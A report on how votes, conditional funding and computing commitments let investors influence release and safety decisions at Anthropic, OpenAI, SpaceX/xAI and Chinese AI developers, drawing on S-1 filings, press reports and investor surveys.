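A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing describes shareholders' rights and the risks to investors, and includes the company's most important contracts. Buyers can sue over false statements, which makes an S-1 better evidence than a press release. SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its filing in May 2026, and Anthropic followed on October 26. OpenAI has not published one, so outsiders must piece together its investors' terms from announcements, press reports and agreements with state governments.

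At all three companies, outside investors have too few votes to make the developer speed up or stop. They have more leverage when they provide money only if the developer meets a target. Computing contracts add to the pressure because the developer must pay for the chips whether or not it has a new model to sell.

### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the rights of each class, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains who holds them. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

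| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
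| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders own about a tenth of the company and control just over half of the general votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but this would not weaken the Class F share. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares in its filing that their votes will usually not affect the result.

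There are two exceptions. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes, so those shareholders decide the result. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no end date. Anthropic kept the same division of rights in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before trading began.

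Anthropic's investors had more formal power before its listing. Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, elected one of the seven directors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If that director did not approve certain new share issues, terms protecting earlier investors from dilution took effect. Now the trust and the founders together elect the whole board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

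Investors lost that seat just as they were giving Anthropic more money than ever. The listing raised $93.5 billion, including the underwriters' extra shares, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion of it, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven companies that make chips or sell computing power (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price. If one of them sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

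Nothing suggests that sovereign investors got better terms. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among them, but none with MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority. The list also includes a general investors' rights agreement. Any separate promises to the two funds are undisclosed, as are MGX's rights at OpenAI.

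SpaceX gives outside shareholders just as little say, but it concentrates control in Elon Musk. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk held 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, while Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1%. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, he elects a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes overall.

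The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the shares in OpenAI's commercial company but appoints all of its directors and can remove them, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Investors have accepted such terms elsewhere. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A developer that investors badly want to own can raise money without giving up control. This protects its founder from shareholders, whether they are angry that the founder delayed a model for safety or worried about safety and being ignored.

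### Who can stop a release

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to resist commercial pressure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who had served as the company's outside counsel, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics that would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic said that the trust could ensure that leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, instead of "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". The trustees own no stake in the company, so they would not lose money from a delay.

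But their influence is indirect. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI, and act mainly by choosing four of the seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Under the pre-listing rules that loops describes, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice would presumably give the directors chosen by the trust time to object.

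The directors appointed by the trust have rarely had a working majority. They first gained one on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Kingston notes. But Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, leaving the board evenly split between three directors the trust had chosen and three others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, so for more than four months the trust could not have relied on its appointees to outvote management.

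The choice of trustees also matters. In late October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may spot conflicts of interest well, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

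The prospectus also does not make clear who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such decisions.

OpenAI's rules are more specific. Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. But under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

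The committee's independence is limited because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

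Future investors could also push OpenAI to seek changes to the agreement. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, a scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Investors have no vote on the committee's power to halt a release, but they could raise or lower the cost of OpenAI's next funding round depending on whether the committee keeps that power.

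### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to Fortune, a power Anthropic called a "failsafe". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post, quoted the company's explanation that supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Investors might never have used this right, but trustees who wanted to stop a profitable release would have had to consider it.

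The listing gave the founders and employees the decisive role. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the Class E shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. An employee who leaves for a rival loses these shares, according to Rijo, so a researcher who moves to OpenAI does not keep their vote in Anthropic's affairs.

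This arrangement gives investors less power over the trust, but the people who can overrule it still have a financial interest in the company. At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised donations. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on growth. In a dispute about safety, they might support the trust, especially if they joined Anthropic because of its mission, or they might oppose it to protect their savings. If the trust and the founders disagreed, the employees' choice could matter more than any fund's.

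Donating shares does not necessarily disperse voting power. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Amodei irrevocable proxies, which are permanent rights to vote on their behalf.

### Money that depends on a target

Investors without votes can still attach conditions to their money. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a nonprofit controlled it and its investors' profits were capped. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

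SoftBank set a tighter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank's announcement, the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI could therefore have lost up to $20 billion if it was still negotiating past the deadline with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose objections could have blocked the restructuring.

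OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment that December. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares without the old cap on returns, but the nonprofit kept control of the company. Under an earlier plan, the nonprofit would have mainly made charitable grants and had little control over the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, and the investors went ahead anyway.

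These terms resemble the buy-back clause in the economic example, which made a cautious founder choose Fast because a quick success would meet the deadline. But releasing a model sooner would not have changed OpenAI's legal form. The investors' conditions clearly influenced how OpenAI was organized, but are weak evidence that they made it release models faster.

Anthropic's agreement with Google is closer to the example. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. A safety delay that caused Anthropic to miss a target could cost it funding as well as sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether it would need to hurry to meet them. The rules allow this for private information a company considers immaterial.

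Going by Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic could probably survive losing the money, though the loss would be painful. It had $131 billion on hand in October and then received $117.6 billion from its share sales, before fees. By contrast, the startup in Chen's model fears running out of money. A developer with its own cash can survive missing a target, as long as it hasn't already promised that cash to someone else.

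Amazon's funding instead depends on specified amounts of computing capacity, which Anthropic also blacked out, and Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%. The capacity condition rewards Anthropic for building and using more data centers, but it need not discourage a long safety test as long as the chips keep arriving.

### Computing bills that act like debt

Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it has in cash. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, and more than three times the company's October cash and share-sale proceeds combined. In October, Mowshowitz had put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

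The payments are spread over years, and Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly. It rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. If growth continues, the commitments may turn out to be affordable or even too small, but Anthropic will owe the money even if growth stops.

Fixed computing bills make a delay more expensive. For example, suppose a developer expects to earn $20 billion in a quarter and spend $14 billion on computing, leaving $6 billion. It then decides to test its new model for longer, which reduces revenue to $16 billion. If it buys computing only as customers use it, its bill falls in proportion to $11.2 billion and it keeps $4.8 billion. If it has already promised to pay $14 billion, it keeps only $2 billion. The delay costs the developer $1.2 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second.

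Fixed bills can also encourage gambling, as Jensen and Meckling described for debt. A binding promise to pay a data-center owner 150 out of the project's proceeds would tempt the lab toward Fast, just as a debt of 150 did in the earlier example, because the owner would go unpaid if the lab went bankrupt.

Under an agreement dated March 31, 2026, Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for leased equipment. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years if unpaid.

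The notes at first ease the pressure on Anthropic, because it can use the chips before it pays for them, but then add to it as the interest builds up. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead, so $1 billion would become about $1.9 billion over five years. Broadcom has thus protected itself against a breach, as Jensen and Meckling would expect a lender to do.

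These commitments may not determine when Anthropic releases a model. During a delay, it can use its chips to serve existing models, test new ones or do safety research. It may also be able to rent some of them out. Anthropic itself rents computing power from SpaceX, xAI's owner, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks despite its commitments.

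Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk therefore has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic to keep growing and paying, even while xAI competes with it.

### What investors learn about the dangers

Companies use the risk factors in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, because an investor who has read a warning will find it hard to claim later that the company hid the danger. This gives Anthropic a reason to mention every serious risk, but it also has a reason to sound like a normal business that investors can trust with their savings.

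Anthropic's filing reflects both. Lichtenberg quotes its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual in a share offering, but Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic treats making its models behave as intended as mostly an ordinary technical problem, and understates both the danger and how much it is willing to give up for safety.

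Anthropic is blunter about competition. It plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI and, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. It also says it will not slow frontier model development on its own and that most such measures need to cover the whole industry. Shareholders who buy on these terms can expect Anthropic to try to keep up with its rivals, and have less reason to expect a long pause while OpenAI and Google continue.

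Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to disappoint investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A director who votes to delay a model can cite that duty. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by a model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company or $2 million in shares, whichever is less.

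SpaceX's filing shows how harm to outsiders can become a risk for investors. According to The Jerusalem Post, its risk factors included investigations of xAI, such as one by Ireland's data protection regulator, and the possible loss of access to certain markets. Regulators around the world had been examining xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced a flood of sexualized images. A ban would hurt shareholders, who do not suffer the harm done to the people in those images. Companies are therefore likely to focus their risk factors on harms for which a regulator or court can penalize them.

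Filings can also be incomplete. SOC Investment Group wrote to complain that SpaceX's disclosures left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a wave of departures, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Losing that many staff might affect a developer's safety work as well as its share price.

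### Influence outside the documents

People with formal power over a company may be unable to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it reversed itself within days under pressure from employees and investors who had no vote on the matter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another early post about the trust, cited that episode to warn against assuming that power in an AI company matches what is on paper.

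An unused power is just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's safety committee never halts a release, it may be too weak to do so, or it may be working well because Altman holds back any model the committee would be likely to stop. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which models OpenAI considered releasing and why it changed its plans. Companies do not have to make much of this public, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

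Suppliers and investors can likewise influence a developer without invoking a contract. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill may choose which customers to supply first, and a fund can tell a founder it will skip the next round if a model is late. The founder may respond before anyone makes a formal demand, and no exhibit to an S-1 would record the conversation.

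## What Chinese state and venture investors demand

Chinese startups rarely publish their contracts with investors, so much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from anonymous interviews. Wang spent a few weeks in China talking to private venture investors, financial advisers, startup employees and former employees of state-owned companies. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) draws on 22 interviews, 17 of them in China with fund managers and policy experts. Two frontier developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, also had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

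Most of the known terms set a deadline or require spending in a particular place. None concerns the safety of an AI model.

### How a 20-year fund becomes impatient

Government guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years. Chinese leaders call their money "patient capital", meaning money that can wait out bad years and absorb failed projects. But by the time the money reaches a company, investors often want a return within three to five years, according to Wang.

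China's economic planning agency and finance ministry launched the national venture capital guidance fund in 2025 with 100 billion yuan. It puts money into three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. Those funds back smaller ones, usually run by private venture firms, that invest in companies.

A fund's private manager may still answer to a government. Li and Ban trace one chain from a national manufacturing fund to a fund in Sichuan province, which holds stakes in a medical technology company and a maker of smart meters. The Sichuan fund's manager is a private firm backed by a holding company that the provincial government owns. Officials may also take part in a fund's decisions. In a survey that Li and Ban cite, government finance departments or state-asset supervisors had final approval in 29% of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee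 in 25%.

Wang found that local officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they favor investments that will show measurable progress before their next promotion review. Private managers also face a deadline, because Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones. Li and Ban's interviewees put the typical horizon of a guidance fund at six or seven years, compared with 10 to 12 for public funds in Europe and South Korea. Many technology companies need 12 to 15 years to mature.

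Suppose a private firm's seven-year fund buys a stake in an AI developer in year three. The firm must sell the stake within four years, even if the national fund that supplied the money has 15 years left. The developer would find it hard to spend two of those four years on an untried training method, or on safety research that might never lead to a product.

Local governments have also been in a hurry to spend. A 2014 change to China's budget law let higher authorities take back money that local governments had left unspent for more than two years. Guidance funds gave local governments somewhere to put the money, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a survey of state investors by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

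### Money that must stay in the region

A reinvestment requirement obliges a fund or company to spend money in the region whose government funded it. Fund managers typically have to invest between 100% and 200% of the government's contribution locally. In Ningbo, a city south of Shanghai, the requirement was 150% in 2019 and 120% in 2023. At the 2023 rate, a manager who receives 1 billion yuan from Ningbo must invest 1.2 billion in Ningbo companies, even if companies in Shanghai look more promising.

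Some cities also pay managers to exceed the minimum. In Foshan, in southern China, a manager whose fund earns more than its target return can keep up to 40% of the extra profit if local investment reaches 150% of the city's contribution. The manager can keep half if local investment exceeds 200%.

Managers and officials pass these conditions on to companies. Wang found that companies often meet them by putting resources into visible short-term projects at the expense of longer-term plans.

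Zhipu's funding may be an example of reinvestment requirements. In September 2024 Zhipu set up a subsidiary with registered capital, the amount its owner commits to pay in, of 300 million yuan. In October it set up another in Tianjin with registered capital of 950 million yuan. In December an industrial fund from Beijing's Daxing district invested 300 million yuan in Zhipu, and a Tianjin fund invested 950 million yuan. The two investments made up 65% of the money raised in the funding rounds that Zhipu completed that month. Reinvestment requirements would produce matching sums like these, but the match does not prove that either fund imposed one.

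A local subsidiary can use up money and managers' time that might have gone to research or testing, though it does not make an AI model more dangerous. Developers with several offers may be able to avoid opening one. KrASIA describes a state investor in Xiamen that sets no reinvestment quota, and a Suzhou fund that asks only that the funds it backs register in the city.

### Buy-back clauses in practice

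Redemption clauses require a company to buy back investors' shares with interest if it misses a target, which can be a deadline for listing on a stock exchange or a level of revenue or valuation. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include such a clause, and that about two-thirds of the clauses make the founder personally liable. Those figures imply that founders risk their own money in more than half of all deals. Some investors have pursued founders' personal assets and had founders who could not pay put on a national blacklist of debtors.

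Other accounts confirm the practice, though not the percentages. The manager of a state fund in Shenzhen told Li and Ban that the fund had filed buy-back claims against several companies that failed to go public in time. KrASIA's *How will China’s government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* also describes a wave of such lawsuits. This evidence covers startups in general, so the clauses may be more or less common among AI developers.

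Suppose an investor pays 100 million yuan for a stake, and the contract requires the company to list within five years or buy the stake back with 8% simple annual interest. If the company misses the deadline, it owes 140 million yuan. It may well be short of cash then, since it has just failed to raise money from the public.

A company can also miss the deadline through no fault of its own. China sharply restricted new listings in 2023 and 2024, which left many startups unable to go public. The Shenzhen manager sympathized with them but told Li and Ban that "we don't want to lose state money".

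Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has made it harder for investors to wait before using a buy-back right. Wang reports that they must use it within six months of the missed target. An investor who gives the company another year may therefore lose the right. Investors also have reason to claim before others take the remaining cash.

In the earlier example, a buy-back deadline made a cautious founder choose Fast over Careful. A listing deadline may have a more mixed effect. It rewards quick revenue growth and impressive new models, but a scandal or a dispute with regulators could delay the listing. The founder therefore has reason to avoid harm that would come to light before the listing, but much less reason to spend money preventing harm that might come later.

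### Who answers for a lost investment

Officials who invest public money may have to answer for losses long after they change jobs. Local governments often work under rules such as "no loss of state assets" and "lifetime accountability", according to KrASIA. Guo Libo, founder of a research firm that studies fund investors, told KrASIA that money from government budgets is relatively flexible, while state-owned assets come under stricter oversight. Many funds mix the two, so managers may treat all of the money cautiously.

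This fear affects who makes decisions. An adviser to state investors said many deals need approval at a meeting of local Communist Party secretaries. A fund manager told Li and Ban that officials were safer staying out of investment decisions because they were then less likely to be blamed for losses.

State fund managers may also gain little when an investment succeeds. The chairman of a state investor in Jiangsu province said its staff earned 300,000 to 400,000 yuan a year, while people doing the same work at private firms earned 5 million to 10 million. Jiangsu responded by setting up a separate investment firm in which the managers could own up to 65%.

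In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first national guidelines for government investment funds. It called for longer evaluation periods and tolerance of normal investment losses, and told local governments not to set up funds solely to attract businesses. The 25 measures in the guidelines also include tighter limits on new funds at lower levels of government, according to Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025).

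Greater tolerance of losses could make officials bolder. In the earlier example, an official chose Fast only if the career benefit of backing a champion was more than 2.6 times the career harm of a failure. Suppose the benefit is twice the harm, so the official chooses Careful. If the guidelines halve the career harm, the benefit becomes four times the harm and the official switches to Fast. The guidelines reduce the penalty for financial losses but give officials no new reason to worry about harm to the public.

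The guidelines seem to have had little effect so far. Wang, writing in 2026, still found short horizons and reinvestment requirements. Some places had rules on tolerating losses before 2025, but KrASIA reported that auditors, state-owned companies and fund managers applied them inconsistently.

A few local governments have gone further. In December 2024, the month before the guidelines came out, a guidance fund in Shenzhen's Futian district extended all the funds it backs by two years. Suzhou New District offers its investment managers "due diligence immunity" to protect them from personal consequences when a risky investment fails. Some investors want a national fund that would bypass local governments altogether. Caixin reported one proposal to raise 1 trillion yuan over five years, invest it for at least ten and give local officials no say over where it goes.

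### Timid investors and a crowded race

Fear of blame may make state investors timid. According to research cited by Li and Ban, local authorities that closely control a fund may prefer established companies about to list, even though these companies need the money least. KrASIA also attributes a shortage of state funds that back young companies to local governments' conservatism.

But some cities have made very large bets. In 2008 Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, put 17.5 billion yuan into the struggling display maker BOE, when the city's annual fiscal revenue was 30 billion yuan. In 2020 it spent another 7 billion yuan to rescue the electric-car maker Nio. It protected itself with a buy-back clause in the BOE deal and sales targets in the Nio deal. BOE earned the city about 20 billion yuan, and both companies brought factories and suppliers to Hefei. These cases are famous because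 they worked, though. An AI developer would also probably bring a city fewer jobs than a car factory.

Wang's main concern is that state investors crowd into the same sectors. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many of them were nearly identical. Chinese companies also proposed more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 but later scrapped more than 100 of them. Many of the completed centers ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, called the rush to build models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

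Caution can itself lead investors to crowd into the same sectors. An official who loses money on an unusual company has to explain that choice alone, while one who loses it in a sector that Beijing has named a priority can point out that everyone else invested there too. Wang accordingly describes many investors in crowded sectors as making "safe bets". They may take little career risk while together paying for far more capacity than the market needs.

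State money was only part of the reason for China's 2023 rush into language models. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could all pay for their own models, and ChatGPT's success attracted private investors around the world. China did not set up its National AI Industry Investment Fund until January 2025.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger rises with the number of teams, but most of the 130 Chinese AI models were never close to the frontier. The price war that followed may matter more than the number of developers. Wang estimates that it cut the price developers charge for access to their models by more than 90% and forced them to update their products quickly. A developer that earns less from each user has less to spend on testing, and one that delays a release may lose customers to a nearly identical rival.

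### What Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed

Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds before its Hong Kong listing. Its state-linked backers included funds from two Beijing districts and Shanghai's Pudong district, and a company owned by the southern city of Zhuhai. Another state-linked fund that invested got 98% of its money from China's national pension reserve. Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, also invested. The founders and their associates kept control of about a third of the shares, more than the 6.7% held by funds of the venture firm Legend Capital or the 4.3% held by the delivery company Meituan.

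These investors had more say over spending than their small stakes suggest. Zhipu spent their money according to a yearly budget they had approved. They also had the right to receive information and, in some cases, to nominate directors. They could therefore have pressed for more or less safety spending, but Zhipu did not disclose how they used this influence.

Investors also paid more for Zhipu's shares after successful launches. Its valuation rose from about 0.4 billion yuan in its first round to 24.4 billion yuan in May 2025, and Zhipu attributed most of the increases to new models. It attributed one increase partly to its chatbot being among the first in China to complete a required regulatory filing. A long gap between models could therefore have lowered the share price in its next round.

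Zhipu also faced a listing deadline. Its investors had redemption rights, which it recorded as a debt. This debt grew by about 9.1 billion yuan between the end of 2022 and June 2025. Zhipu had 2.55 billion yuan in cash in June 2025, so it could not have repaid all its investors if they had been able to demand their money back at once.

The investors gave up these rights just before Zhipu applied to list in June 2025, but the rights would return if Zhipu withdrew its application, if regulators or the exchange rejected it, or if the company failed to list within 12 months. Zhipu listed more than five months before that deadline. It had released one major model in July and another in September, which might reflect pressure to impress buyers of its shares. But its rivals were also releasing models quickly, and Zhipu might have kept the same pace without a deadline.

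Zhipu expected to net HK$4.17 billion from the listing, Qi reported in the South China Morning Post. It planned to spend 70% on research and development for its general-purpose models, 10% on the platform through which it sells them, 10% on business partnerships and investments, and 10% on general expenses. The research budget may include some safety work, but safety was not one of the main spending categories.

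Zhipu may soon have raised most of its money from public shareholders. Caixin reported that the company plans to list in Shanghai, which would raise nearly twice as much as all eight private rounds combined. Public shareholders cannot demand a buy-back, but they can sell their shares if the company disappoints them.

MiniMax also made a net loss of $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. It spent $180.3 million on research and development in that period, more than three times its revenue. It warned investors that misuse of its models could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

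Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax in September 2025, alleging that its video generator copied their characters. MiniMax estimated that it could have to pay up to $75 million, about 42% of its research spending in those nine months. A possible loss of that size gives shareholders a reason to care about copyright.

MiniMax also told investors that competition was pushing leading developers to spend on "alignment and safety features", along with better algorithms and more computing power. This fits Tsoy's argument that customers will pay for some kinds of safety. But MiniMax was describing the market, and did not commit to a particular amount of safety spending or to delaying a model that failed a test.

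### How DeepSeek reversed the usual terms

DeepSeek got much better terms in its June 2026 round than most Chinese startups, which must promise their investors a way to exit. Its commercial investors reportedly received no votes and agreed not to sell their shares for five years.

A typical Chinese venture fund would struggle to accept this lock-up. A seven-year fund that invested in its first year would have at most two years after the lock-up to sell its shares. Tencent and CATL, the largest outside investors, are operating companies with no fixed end date. They also had little bargaining power, because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was supplying much of the money himself.

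DeepSeek can therefore spend years on research or hold back a model without missing a deadline set by these investors. But if Liang wanted to release a dangerous model, they couldn't vote against it or threaten to sell.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, by contrast, was reportedly allowed to invest directly and keep its voting rights. The state set it up with 60 billion yuan to back young companies throughout the AI industry, and the fund's investment in DeepSeek used less than 2% of that.

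The fund's stake is far too small to outvote Liang, but it may give officials a regular way to ask questions and learn about DeepSeek's plans. But officials hardly need shares to influence DeepSeek, since the Chinese government can regulate its products and restrict its foreign investors. If DeepSeek changed a decision, it would be hard to tell whether the fund's votes or the government's other powers were the reason.

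### Safety and political control

Wang, Li and Ban, and KrASIA describe conditions about listings, revenue, jobs, taxes, local investment and progress in favored technologies. None of them mentions an investor requiring a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to let outside experts examine them before release. Developers may still do this work for other reasons, such as customer demand or their researchers' belief that it is important.

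The Chinese state restricts what AI models may generate. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. Many must also complete a security assessment and file their models with the authorities. MiniMax warned investors that the authorities could make it restrict or withdraw features because of unlawful content.

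Political censorship and protection against serious harm are different goals. A chatbot that refuses to discuss banned political subjects may still help someone break into a hospital's computers. A developer could work hard to prevent cyberattacks and still break the law because its model criticized the Communist Party. If researchers counted all spending on compliance with content rules as safety spending, they would overstate how much Chinese developers do to prevent external harm.

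The two goals overlap. The same rules require developers to prevent discrimination and protect personal information, and a team that learns to block political content may be able to use similar methods to block instructions for making weapons. A state shareholder that wants a model to pass its official review may therefore encourage some useful safety work, but it would have little reason to ask for protection against dangers the review does not cover.

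## Experiments and surveys of investors

In China, government-linked backers of venture and private-equity funds each invested about six times as much as private backers between 2015 and 2019, and focused more on manufacturing and inland provinces. A fund manager who avoids government-linked backers might therefore dislike the industry or the region rather than the state. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, used a field experiment to separate these explanations.

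### How Chinese fund managers rate government money

In late 2019 the three economists worked with Zero2IPO, the leading data provider for China's venture and private-equity market, which sent a survey to 1,600 fund managers. The 688 who responded together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each manager read 20 short profiles of hypothetical backers and rated from 1 to 10 how interested they would be in taking each backer's money. One profile described an institution that a state-owned firm had set up in Guangdong in 2007 with 1 billion yuan in registered capital. A computer picked the details of each profile at random, including whether the backer had government ties. Backers with and without ties were therefore alike on average in size, location and industry, so the ties must have caused any systematic difference in ratings.

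Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors of the kind they preferred, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Managers had to assume that each investor they rated already wanted to invest, so that a low rating would not simply mean the manager expected a refusal.

Government ties lowered a backer's rating by 0.114 points, from an average of about 6.4. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid them. But the effect is small next to others in the same experiment, such as a Beijing headquarters, which raised a rating by almost twice as much. The effect of government ties also fell to 0.079 points when the economists compared only ratings by the same manager. Most managers would probably still take the state's money if they had no better offer.

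| Whose ratings, and of which backers | Effect of government ties (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| All managers, any government tie | −0.114 |
| All managers, central government | −0.327 |
| All managers, provincial government | −0.112 |
| All managers, local government | +0.105 (could be chance) |
| Private managers, any government tie | −0.173 |
| Managers with some state ownership, any government tie | +0.016 (could be chance) |

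Local governments can speed up permits and reduce taxes for young companies, which may make up for their drawbacks as backers. Partly state-owned managers did not mind government backers, while the private managers with the best records disliked them most. The gap between private and partly state-owned managers is less certain than it appears in the table, because it could be due to chance when each manager's ratings are compared only with that manager's other ratings.

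If the best private managers turn down government money, companies that receive it will tend to have weaker investors from the start. Any difference in how those companies later behave might come from having weaker investors rather than from the state's demands.

Other backers had the opposite reaction to government money. In a parallel experiment, 312 of them rated hypothetical fund managers, and nothing raised a manager's rating more than already having government investors, which added 0.65 points. State money may therefore make it easier to raise private money, even for a manager who finds the state difficult to work with.

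To find out why government ties made managers less interested in the experiment, Colonnelli and colleagues returned to 361 of the managers in late 2021 and asked about the advantages and disadvantages of government backers. The main disadvantage managers named most often was interference in investment decisions after the money arrived. Interference also came up in nearly three-quarters of 127 answers to an open question from 2019. The managers who named it as the main problem in 2021 had shown the strongest dislike of government ties in the experiment.

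Difficulty assessing government backers does not seem to explain the low ratings private managers gave them. Managers who had taken government money before did not rate such backers significantly differently from other managers, and people who had worked for the state disliked them too. Local governments are harder to assess than central agencies, yet managers did not rate them lower.

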